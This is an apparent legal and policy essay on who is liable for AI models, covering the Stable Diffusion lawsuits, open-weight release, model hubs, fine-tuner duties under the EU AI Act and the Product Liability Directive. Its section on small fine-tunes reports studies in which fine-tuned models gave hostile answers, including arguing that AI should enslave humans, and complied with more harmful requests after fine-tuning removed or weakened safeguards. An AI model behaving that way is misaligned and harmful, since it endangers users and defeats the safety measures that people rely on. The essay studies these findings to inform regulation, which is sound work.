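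Suppliers may deserve more protection in copyright cases. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, so a service with millions of users could face very large damages and might cut off lawful customers to avoid them. The copyright owner can also sue the infringing user, but in a case like Garcia's the user is the victim, so the companies behind the product are the only possible defendants.

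The contrast between the two cases is partly procedural. Cox won on a full record after a 12-day trial and two appeals, whereas Google lost only a preliminary motion.

The aiding-and-abetting standards in the two cases are also more similar than the results suggest. If a court applied the Florida test to Cox, the notices would be strong evidence of knowledge, but the claim would probably still fail because Cox gave every customer the same routine service. Google's alleged assistance was more specific to one customer. A developer can therefore reduce its risk by selling the same model to everyone and staying out of its customers' design decisions. This incentive is awkward because a deployer building an app for teenagers may need the developer's help to make it safe.

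## Open weights: Stable Diffusion and the loss of control at release

A developer that publishes its model's weights has even less contact with its users than one that sells everyone the same standard access. Courts have dealt with this in two lawsuits over Stable Diffusion, an image generator that several organisations made together in 2022.

### The makers and Getty's claim

Academics at CompVis, a research group at the University of Munich, designed Stable Diffusion with Patrick Esser of the company Runway. Stability AI, a British start-up, provided the computing power. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled links to 5.85 billion captioned web images, parts of which became the training data, and Hugging Face hosted the finished weights. People had downloaded the model more than 200,000 times by October 2022, according to a press report cited in the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images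 (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). DreamStudio, Stability's paid website for using the model, had more than 1.5 million users.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability in January 2023 but dropped its main copyright claims during the trial. It had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in Britain, and Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples of infringing pictures.

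Two claims remained. Getty said some of the model's pictures infringed its trade marks because they carried versions of the Getty and iStock watermarks. It also argued that the weights were an infringing copy of its photographs.

### Which releases Stability answered for

Before considering the watermarks, the judge, Joanna Smith, had to decide which releases were Stability's.

| Version | How users got it | Was Stability answerable for the release? | Trade mark result |
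|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | Download from CompVis's pages | No | None |
| 1.1 to 1.4 | Stability's API; DreamStudio for 1.4 only | Yes | Infringed iStock's marks |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Download from Stability's pages, API, DreamStudio | Yes | Infringed Getty's marks |
| XL | Mostly download, API or DreamStudio | Yes | No proof that any UK user had produced a watermark |
| 1.6 | Stability's own servers only | Yes | No proof that any UK user had produced a watermark |

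Getty pointed out that Stability had announced the first release on its own website, linked to the download pages and called the model "our" model in emails. The judge saw this wording as a reflection of the collaboration. CompVis had published the files on its own pages, under a licence that named Esser and another researcher as copyright owners. The judge treated Stability's links as information about where to find the files.

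Stability was therefore answerable for version 1.4 when someone used it on DreamStudio, but not when they downloaded it from CompVis.

This test is easy to apply, because a court only has to establish who published the file. However, it seems a company could avoid liability by paying for a model and letting a university release it. The result depended partly on Getty's having expressly given up any claim that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis. The judge therefore considered only direct liability, for which even commissioning the release would not have been enough. Another claimant could argue joint liability and might succeed.

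### Developer or user as the source of a picture

Getty had to show that Stability itself used the marks. The test was active behaviour and control, the same test the Berlin court later applied to Google. Stability argued that the user was completely in control because they wrote the prompt. When the judge questioned this, Stability's barrister accepted that it was an overstatement.

The judge relied on Professor Farid, a technical expert, who compared the model with Photoshop. He said that someone painting in Photoshop places every pixel, but with Stable Diffusion "at some point I push a button and I lose control". A user cannot get a picture of a dog from a model that was never trained on one, however detailed the prompt.

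The experts agreed that the watermarks appeared because many photographs in the training data carried them. Stability had more control over its hosted services, where it filtered prompts and pictures, than over downloaded copies, where users could change the code and train the model further. But from version 2.0 onwards it had chosen the training data and written the code that people downloaded, and the judge considered this enough control even for downloaded copies. Hardly any users want a watermark across a picture, so she found that Stability was "the only entity with any control in any meaningful sense" over whether one appeared.

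Stability also pointed out that Getty itself held users responsible when they prompted the model to produce images of child abuse. The judge accepted this, but said watermarks were different because they can appear without being requested. Her distinction suggests a workable rule for open models: users answer for what they deliberately request, and the developer answers for unrequested flaws. It does not settle whether a developer should also be liable for making a harmful request easy to fulfil.

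The Berlin court thought Google had only created technical conditions, but the English judge found that Stability had done more. The difference may be partly factual, because Google's answers largely repeated what was already on the web, whereas Stable Diffusion made new pictures.

Getty's victory was small. The judge based it on a handful of example pictures, could not tell how many similar ones existed, and called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope".

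### Are the weights a copy?

British law prohibits a business from importing or distributing an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. The judge held that an electronic file can be an article, but that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, if only briefly. Both sides accepted that Stable Diffusion's weights never stored Getty's photographs. Training on the photographs had changed the weights but had not made them a copy, so she dismissed the claim.

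A week later the Munich court took a different view in *GEMA v OpenAI*, treating song lyrics that a model had memorised as copies inside the model. The chatbot could reproduce those lyrics, so a court could accept both rulings by asking what a particular model has memorised.

The judge said that if she were wrong, each download in Britain would count as an import, and Stability would be distributing infringing copies through Hugging Face. Stability would also have known enough to be liable, because its staff had discussed the need to remove watermarks from the training data in June 2022. But using DreamStudio would still not infringe, because the model stays on servers abroad.

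The appeal could therefore make publishing weights riskier than hosting them, even though the developer controls a hosted model more closely. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the copyright claim but refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks (Popple and Acton, 2026). She thought the copyright point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in 2026. The appeal will not decide whether training on Getty's photographs was lawful. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* notes that the judge added wording to her order clarifying that she had not ruled on the claims Getty withdrew.

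### Andersen v. Stability AI: four companies, four roles

In the United States, a group of artists including the illustrator Sarah Andersen have sued four companies over image generators. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick, of the federal court in northern California, allowed copyright claims against all four to proceed.

The artists allege that Stability and Runway copied their work to train Stable Diffusion, and that the companies induced other people to infringe by distributing the model. They say Midjourney trained its own image generator on their work. Midjourney also faces trade mark claims, partly because it publicised a list of artists whose styles its product could imitate.

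DeviantArt, a website for artists, is the closest of the four to a pure deployer. Its image tool, DreamUp, ran on Stable Diffusion. The claim against it relies on the theory that the weights contain copies of the artists' work, so that a company can infringe by using the model in a product. DeviantArt objected that countless other users of the model would then be liable too. The judge left this question for a later stage. If he took the English court's view of the weights, the claim against DeviantArt would probably fail, while the claims about training would continue.

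The order came 19 months before *Cox v. Sony*. *Cox* does not affect the direct claims, but the artists now need evidence that Stability and Runway actively promoted infringement to support their inducement claim. Judge Orrick had relied partly on a statement by Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. That statement may be weaker evidence after *Cox* because it describes what the model can do without encouraging anyone to infringe.

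The 2024 order only allowed the claims to go ahead, so the artists still had to prove that the model contains copies. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* describes a separate suit in which a car photography company, Evox Productions, alleges that Stability, Runway and DeviantArt trained image generators on its pictures. If Evox proves that DeviantArt took part in training, it does not have to argue that merely running someone else's model is infringement.

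### Control before and after release

Before release, a developer can change almost everything about an open model. The developer chooses the data, tests the results, writes the documentation and decides who gets access. The makers of Stable Diffusion used some of this control. For version 1.2, they continued training on data filtered to remove images that were more likely than not to carry a watermark. The filter was imperfect, and this version still produced one of the pictures that infringed iStock's marks.

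The makers also had some warning of misuse. On 8 August 2022, two weeks before the public release, Apolinário Passos of Hugging Face wrote in a group chat that someone might use the open model without its safeguards to generate "horrible things". He was worried about reputation and suggested giving the research model a different name from Stability's filtered service.

After release, the developer may learn much more. Users discussed the watermarks on Reddit, and some emailed Stability about them. Stability could change DreamStudio or train the next version on cleaner data, but it could not change the copies on other people's computers. Removing the original listing would not have solved this either. When Runway deleted version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, other users uploaded replacements.

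*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) discusses a general form of this problem, the Collingridge dilemma. The effects of a new technology are hard to predict while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are clear, it is hard to change. Most technologies become harder to change gradually, but a developer of open weights loses most of its control on the day of release.

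Developers can reduce the problem by releasing a model in stages. Stability and its partners gave researchers access to Stable Diffusion 12 days before the public, which left little time to learn from them. With a longer period on a hosted service, the developer could learn more by observing real use and could still withdraw the model. Stability kept version 1.6 on its own servers and never published the weights.

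### Licences as a means of control

A licence is one of the few controls a developer keeps after release. The licence for Stable Diffusion version 2 banned unlawful use, harassment and the exploitation of minors, and applied the same restrictions to modified versions. It also made users "accountable for the Output". On its page for version 1, CompVis advised against using the weights in products without additional safety mechanisms.

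These terms can discourage misuse by a company that wants to obey the law, and they give the developer a contractual claim against one that does not. But the developer first has to find out who broke the terms, which is difficult with downloaded copies. A licence is therefore likely to work better against businesses that use the model openly than against anonymous users, who may cause the most serious harm.

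Licence terms also did little to protect Stability. Under DreamStudio's terms, users were solely responsible for what they generated. The judge held that even reading and remembering such terms would not give a user control over the watermarks. A ban on a particular misuse may even count against the developer, because it shows that the developer foresaw that misuse.

Documentation is more useful to deployers, who need to know about a model's flaws before they build on it. The documents for version 1 disclosed that the training data contained adult material, and those for version 2 also described a filter. The documents for the XL models mentioned neither, so deployers who chose them learned less about their training data.

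### Should responsibility end at release?

One response to the timing problem is to judge the developer on its decision to release the model. Release is the last moment when anyone can protect every future user and victim, and the developer then knows the model better than anyone else. Kochetkov cites the argument that society should intervene early, during design and deployment, because later corrections are difficult. He proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's capacity to act. His study covers authors' rights in training data, not liability for outputs, but the same principle would put much of the responsibility for an open model on whoever decides to release it.

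The evidence in the Getty case suggests that a court could review such a decision. Internal messages showed what Stability knew about watermarks before the first release. In February 2023 an employee wrote that none of the models then in development was fit for release, partly because they reproduced logos and copyrighted art. Stability released the XL models later that year, and Getty could not prove that anyone in Britain had produced its watermarks with them. Better filtering may be the reason, although Stability's own expert could only assume that the filtering had improved.

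The opposing view is that the developer's responsibility should end at release, because other people then decide how to use the model. A Stability witness accepted that British downloads of the later versions may have run into the millions. No developer could supervise that many copies, so if it were liable for any harm people did with them, its only real precaution would be not to publish. Such liability would be especially hard on university researchers like those at CompVis, who gave the model away with warnings. The Chinese guidance on open-source modules seems to reflect a similar concern, and the EU excludes some free software from product liability.

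The loss of control at release is a good argument against holding developers responsible for everything that happens later, but it does not excuse a flaw already in the released weights. The unmodified Stable Diffusion model produced watermarks that no user could reasonably have prevented. The case for judging developers on the release itself is therefore stronger, provided that courts consider only what the developer knew or could have discovered at the time. Otherwise developers would be blamed for misuse that became obvious only in hindsight.

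Responsibility is harder to assign when a fine-tuner removes a model's safeguards. The fine-tuner chooses to remove them, but developers know that people do this and that even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken a model's protections. A developer that relies on safeguards it expects others to remove has arguably not made the model safe to publish. It could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder for a fine-tuner to reverse without finding that material elsewhere.

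Neither lawsuit tests this approach directly. Getty won on trade marks without having to prove that the release was careless, and the artists' claims are about copying. A court hearing a negligence claim would have to decide how much testing an open model needs before release, and whether a warning is enough when the likely victim will never read it.

### Model hubs as hosts

The hosting exemption fits model hubs such as Hugging Face and Civitai better than it fits any other company in the chain, because hubs store files that users upload and can remove a file when a notice identifies it.

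Under the Digital Services Act, a host must let people submit notices electronically and must normally give the uploader reasons if it removes something. On Hugging Face, users can report a model's page, and the company may ask the uploader for changes, restrict access or take the page down. Civitai, which specialises in image models and LoRAs, also takes reports, but goes further and bans whole categories of model. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models that imitate real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. A hub that removes a model may therefore achieve little unless others remove the same files.

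A hub may also struggle to tell whether a notice is justified. When Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion in October 2022, Stability asked Hugging Face to remove it, calling it a leak of Stability's intellectual property, then withdrew the request. Both companies had helped to create the earlier versions, and Hugging Face could not have told from the file who had the right to publish the new one.

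Notices that work against a character LoRA, like those in the Ultraman case, are less useful against a general model, because most of what it produces is lawful. That could change in Britain if the Court of Appeal decides in the Getty appeal that weights can be an infringing copy even though they store no photographs. Getty could then report every listing of Stable Diffusion. A hub that received a notice would have reason to believe it was distributing an infringing copy, and would probably have to remove the model or risk liability.

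Hubs can also lose their neutral position. Civitai lets people train LoRAs and generate pictures on its own site, which makes it more like the Hangzhou platform than a store of files. It would have difficulty claiming to be a host for the pictures that its own service generates.

Hugging Face has a stronger claim to neutrality, but its part in the launch of Stable Diffusion complicates that claim. Passos joined the discussion of the model's risks before the release, and Stability's announcement quoted him as happy to collaborate on releasing it safely. In *AGCOM*, Google lost its neutral role for channels that it had examined before doing business with them. A hub that helps launch a model might similarly know too much about it to count as a neutral host, although knowing that people could misuse a model is less specific than knowing what a channel shows. That would be unfortunate, because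 the hub's advice may be most useful just before release, while the developer can still act on it.

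## When a fine-tuner becomes the provider under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties in advance, whereas the judge in the Getty case had to decide afterwards which releases of Stable Diffusion were Stability's. Most of the Act's duties fall on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Deployers have fewer duties, but a company that changes someone else's system can become a provider, sometimes without realizing it.

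Being a provider does not automatically make a company liable for damages, because the Act sets regulatory duties and leaves compensation to other laws. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg still expect national courts to consider the provider's duties when deciding how careful a company should have been. In some countries, including Germany, a victim can also claim damages if a company breaks a statute that protects individuals, and Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is such a statute.

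### Name, modification and purpose

Article 25 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment, education or law enforcement, or as a safety component of a regulated product. It lists three situations in which another company becomes the provider.

A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. This applies even if the company changed nothing and doesn't know how the system works. Hacker and Holweg justify this by pointing out that customers' trust in the brand extends to the system.

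A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A later change is substantial if it was not foreseen in that assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then needs a new assessment.

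The last trigger is a change of purpose that makes an ordinary system high-risk. A company that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it makes no technical changes.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper in a series with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, applies these rules to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds a tool that analyses video recordings. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less clear whether retraining the software on the past year's applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, would count on its own.

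If the vendor planned for yearly retraining and assessed its effects in the original assessment, the retailer can retrain without becoming a provider. How broadly the vendor describes future changes can therefore affect who has to carry out later assessments.

Experts also disagree about when a change of purpose makes a company a provider. Hacker and Holweg think this happens as soon as its HR department uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates, even if someone checks the result by hand. CERRE is less sure about staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. This caution seems right for summaries, but a comparison that ranks candidates is much closer to the ranking software that the Act regulates.

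When one of the triggers applies, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system under Article 25. It must still cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information, which gives the new provider some access to the knowledge it lacks. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

The triggers depend on an identifiable company having changed a system or its purpose. CERRE describes a hospital where one program scores patients' surgical risk, and two others use the score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. The vendor of the first program recalibrates it under a plan that the original assessment covered. The alarm program may then perform worse, even though nobody has changed it and no one has made a substantial modification. An AI agent could cause a similar problem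 by taking on high-risk tasks that no one assigned to it.

### Which duties apply now

Article 25 will have little practical effect until the high-risk duties apply, and the EU has postponed those. An amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the regulation moved the date for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, get another 12 months, until August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, notes that they did not roll back anything already in force.

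The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because these duties already apply, a fine-tuner's main concern for now is whether it has become the provider of a general-purpose model.

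### A third of the original training compute

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its provider must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough for these extra duties if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

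Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the fine-tuner becomes its provider. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute (the number of operations used to train it).

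If a developer trained a base model with 3×10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴ operations. A fine-tune that uses 10²¹ operations is at a thousandth of that. A company that rents eight AI chips, each performing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could finish that fine-tune in under four days but would need about ten years on the same chips to reach the threshold.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of training data. Ordinary fine-tuning does not change the model's size, so a fine-tuner reaches the compute threshold for becoming the provider only if it processes about a third as much data as the original developer did.

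Many developers do not publish how much compute they used to train their models. If a fine-tuner cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations.

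| Base model | Threshold if the fine-tuner knows the original compute | Threshold if it cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10²⁴ operations, no systemic risk | 10²⁴ | About 3.3×10²² |
| 6×10²⁵ operations, systemic risk | 2×10²⁵ | About 3.3×10²⁴ |

The fallback is thirty times stricter in the first example and six times stricter in the second. Not knowing the original model's training compute therefore does not help a fine-tuner here, though it might under a knowledge test. But the developer decides whether to publish that figure, and can lower the threshold for its customers by withholding it. This hardly matters for small fine-tunes, because 10²¹ operations is only 3% of the lower fallback.

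A footnote in the guidelines also includes a control test. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the developer has modified the model. Because the developer keeps the weights, the customer might not count as a modifier, even though it chose the training data. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, took into account who had supplied the training pictures.

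If a fine-tuner becomes a provider by modifying a model without systemic risk, its duties cover only its own changes and the data it added. If the base model has systemic risk, the fine-tuner must notify the Commission and meet the full duties to assess and reduce that risk.

The guidelines are not binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They call the one-third figure "indicative", so a smaller modification with serious effects could still count. The FAQ is firmer and limits provider status for modifiers to exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed a third. A fine-tuner reading both would reasonably conclude that the Commission will not treat it as a provider if it stays below that threshold.

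The Commission's consultation draft had a second rule for systemic risk. As Hacker and Holweg describe it, a modifier would also have become a provider if its modification brought the total training compute above 10²⁵ operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10²⁴ operations and another adds 2×10²⁴. The total is over 10²⁵, but the addition is less than a third of the original. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines omits this rule. Hacker and Holweg had welcomed it because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting up the training. The Commission can still attribute the extra training to the first company if the second acted on its behalf.

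### The case for a compute line

A compute threshold is easy to apply. A fine-tuner can estimate its compute from the number of chips and the hours it plans to use them, so it knows before it starts whether it will become a provider. A regulator can check the estimate against invoices. They don't have to agree on what counts as dangerous behaviour or pay for an evaluation.

The Commission also deliberately set the threshold high so that most companies could adapt existing models without taking on a provider's duties. A start-up that fine-tunes a model to summarise building regulations would gain little from writing a compliance file, and might not build the product if one were required. A relative threshold also treats models of different sizes alike, since fine-tuning a small model on the same data requires less compute.

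There is also an economic argument for putting most duties on the developer, who can usually add a safeguard at the lowest cost. Hacker and Holweg make this argument when they discuss which models the Act should cover.

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, but expects the number to grow. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that supports this expectation. The later stages of training may have accounted for 40% of all the compute used to train OpenAI's model o1, which is two-thirds as much as the earlier stages used. An outside company that did proportionally as much extra training on someone else's base model would easily meet the criterion and become the provider of the modified model.

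The Commission's justification is weaker on foreseeability. The Commission argues that the modifier should assess how such a large modification changes the model's systemic risk, because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee this. That suggests that a developer can foresee the effects of small modifications, or that those effects are too minor to matter. Fine-tuning experiments give reasons to doubt both.

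### Small fine-tunes and safety behaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code containing security flaws that the user had not asked for. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. An extended version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported rates of up to half in some models.

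The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted the flaws for a computer security class. This model did not become hostile. Because the code was identical, a fine-tuner that inspected only the code could not have predicted which model would become hostile.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an open model from Meta on data that included popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The model complied with almost no harmful test requests before this training and roughly one in six afterwards, although the researchers had not tried to make it less safe.

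These experiments measure answers to test questions and do not show how often the models would hurt anyone in use. Betley and colleagues chose questions likely to reveal the problem, and most of the answers were still normal. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also make a model safer. But the results are enough to show that compute is a poor guide to changes in safety behaviour. The fine-tunes used a few thousand examples, a negligible fraction of the data behind a large model, so they took far less than a third of the original compute.

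They also make it harder to decide who should have known. The fine-tuner may see nothing wrong with its data, and the developer may never see the data, so neither has actual knowledge of the problem. The fine-tuner could discover it by testing the finished model, which is a good argument for saying the fine-tuner had constructive knowledge. The developer can know only that such problems occur, but that may be enough to require a warning.

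### Adding a scan for consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add a second test. A company would become the provider if it used more than a third of the original compute, or if a "consequence scan" showed that its changes created major new risks. Such a scan assesses in advance how a product might fail, how severe the harm would be and how likely anyone is to notice. They adapt it from engineering methods that manufacturers use to find weak points in a design.

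The scan would also cover changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to documents that it searches before answering. A company that connected a model to an ordinary corporate archive would not become a provider, but it might if the documents came from a nuclear oversight agency. For fine-tuning, Hacker and Holweg give the example of a dataset of news reports about alleged crimes, which could cause a model to generate false accusations against innocent people. They would treat the fine-tuner as a provider even if the fine-tuning used very little compute.

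Under this test, the fine-tuner has to know its data and the likely uses of its model. It would prove its case with a written scan and, for riskier changes, test results. A small company would have to do more than under the compute threshold, but much less than if it had to fully evaluate every fine-tune.

The test works best when the danger is visible in the fine-tuning data. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model unexpectedly, yet they expect well-curated industrial data to raise no major concerns. A scan of the ordinary instructions in the 2023 experiment would probably have found nothing dangerous. The test would be stronger if every fine-tuner of a widely used model also had to test it on a short set of standard safety questions before release.

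Hacker and Holweg propose deciding liability after an accident by comparing the original model with the modified one. Suppose the modified model gives dangerous advice about medicines in 40 of 1,000 test conversations. If the original does so in none, the fine-tuner would be liable, and if it does so in 38, the developer would be. If both contributed, for example because the fine-tuner made an existing tendency much worse, both could be jointly and severally liable. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same idea of substantial modification in product liability law, so that a new provider would also count as a new manufacturer.

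This comparison is a practical way to find out whose part failed. It requires a copy of the original, which is easy to keep if the weights are published but depends on the developer if the model is hosted. A developer that retires an old version could remove the evidence that would clear its customer, so a careful fine-tuner would test the original before changing it and keep the results.

The comparison is less convincing when the original model passes every test but loses its safeguards after harmless fine-tuning. Under Hacker and Holweg's rule, the fine-tuner would be responsible because its change caused the behaviour. Yet the developer may have known that the safeguards were fragile. Hacker and Holweg accept that a developer can be liable if it fails to warn about limitations it knows of, and that exception seems to apply well here.

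### Measuring how far behaviour has changed

A regulator could also measure the change itself before anything goes wrong. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe ways to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. One is to compare the overall capabilities of the original and modified models. Another is to compare their answers to the same questions one by one. The study also considers indirect measures, such as the compute and data used for fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines drew on the centre's work but adopted an indirect measure.

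Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that an overall score would miss. Two versions of a model might each refuse 95 of the same 100 harmful requests but comply with a different five. The fine-tuner would need access to both versions, and the recorded answers would be its evidence. It would not need to understand why the model had changed.

A large change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous. Fine-tuning a model to reply in Latvian would alter nearly every answer without adding much risk, while a change to one answer in a thousand could be serious if that answer concerned explosives. The study proposes its measurements as one part of a broader assessment, and a regulator would still have to decide which changes matter.

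### Duties for the fine-tuner or the developer

Williams and colleagues focus less on the exact threshold than on who can reduce the risk. They use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model, including by building a scaffold, and they consider three policies.

A government could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring those most likely to create serious risks to test their modified models for dangerous capabilities and report incidents. The fine-tuner would then have to know what its changes had done, and test reports would be the main evidence. But the fine-tuner may have too little information about the base model to test the modified one properly. A duty on all downstream developers would also be hard to enforce because there are so many of them, from individuals to large corporations.

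A government could instead make the original developer responsible for reducing the risks of later modification, for example by limiting what customers can change. The relevant evidence would be the developer's safeguards and its tests of how well they survive fine-tuning. This approach suits hosted models, because a developer that runs the fine-tuning can inspect the data and test the result before the customer uses it. But the developer can't foresee every modification and might restrict useful ones to protect itself.

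The third policy is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify how existing tort law applies. This would cost small firms the least, but a court would decide whether the fine-tuner had taken reasonable care only after someone had been hurt. The fine-tuner could use records of its testing in its defence.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers, and some duties on original developers to limit the risks of modification. They would add targeted duties for downstream developers if they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This approach is more flexible than a single compute threshold, and it fits the experiments better because it does not depend on small fine-tunes being safe.

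The recommendation is hardest to carry out for published weights, because the original developer can act only before release. Direct duties on fine-tuners would matter most here, but a regulator would have to find the fine-tuners to enforce them. If a fine-tuner publishes under a pseudonym from outside the EU, the only company the regulator can reach may be the hub that stores the file.

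## The EU Product Liability Directive: the manufacturer's control

The AI Act's duties and fines do not compensate anyone. Someone injured by an AI system in the EU can claim damages under the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), which replaces a 1985 law. The claimant must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Because liability is strict, the manufacturer's knowledge matters much less than its control over the product. That control affects whom the victim can sue and how long a company remains liable.

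### Software as a product

The old directive left doubt about what counted as a product. The European Parliament and Council's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly includes software. According to its recitals, this covers AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or on the supplier's servers. A hosted chatbot can therefore be a product, as can a downloaded program.

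Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover an e-book that contains a dangerous error. A chatbot's answer is harder to classify. If a health app tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose, the company might argue that the harm came from information, not a product. The patient could reply that the software calculated the dose wrongly and that, according to the recitals, software can cause damage when it runs. The patient's argument seems stronger for an app that calculates doses than for a general chatbot that repeats a mistake from a website.

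A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which can include users' lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not be a complete defence. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. The maker of an agent therefore cannot escape liability merely by showing that nobody told the agent to do what it did.

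### Start date and national laws

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier products. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one from the date of the modification, even if the change came from an update or the system's own continuous learning. A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update.

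Member states have until 9 December to pass laws implementing the directive. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament adopted its new law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria had not put a government bill before parliament by 4 December.

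A directive does not normally create obligations between private parties until a state turns it into national law. If Austria is late in doing so, someone injured there may have to sue a private company under the older rules.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product (even for its own use), has someone else develop it, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product. An insurer that rents a model and sells an assistant under its own brand would be the assistant's manufacturer, but a deployer that buys a finished agent and uses it under the vendor's name would not be the agent's manufacturer.

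Many developers are outside the EU, so the directive also lets victims sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If the victim cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

The same rule applies to an online marketplace if an average consumer would believe that the marketplace or a trader it controls supplies the product. A model hub that clearly shows who uploaded each file should usually fall outside the rule.

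### What "manufacturer's control" means

A manufacturer controls a change to its product if it makes the change, or authorises or consents to someone else making it. The change may be a new component, an update or a modification. The product also remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, directly or through another company.

According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to another company's component merely by making the connection possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others. It does consent if it presents the component as part of its product. In the recitals' example, a manufacturer presents a smart television as including a video app, but the buyer must download the app from another company's website. The television manufacturer is liable for a defect in the app, alongside the app's maker.

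This distinction will matter for agents because users can connect them to many outside tools. A company that advertises its household agent as including another firm's heating controls would probably answer for defects in those controls. If the agent only supports a common standard for connecting tools, the company would probably not answer for defects in the tools users choose to connect.

A manufacturer's unused powers also count as control under the directive, so the ability to supply an update is enough to keep the product within its control. By contrast, it is uncertain under the American component-parts doctrine whether a developer's unused power to add a filter would make it a participant in the product's design.

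### The base model as a component

A base model built into another company's product is a component. A model that the product reaches through an API is probably one too, because a digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions.

If a defective model makes the whole product defective, the victim can sue both the product's manufacturer and the model's developer. The manufacturer is liable for the model even if it cannot change the weights. *Law at the Speed of AI* takes the opposite approach and holds a company responsible only for the layers it controls. Under the directive, the victim does not have to show which company controlled which layer, and the companies can dispute that among themselves afterwards.

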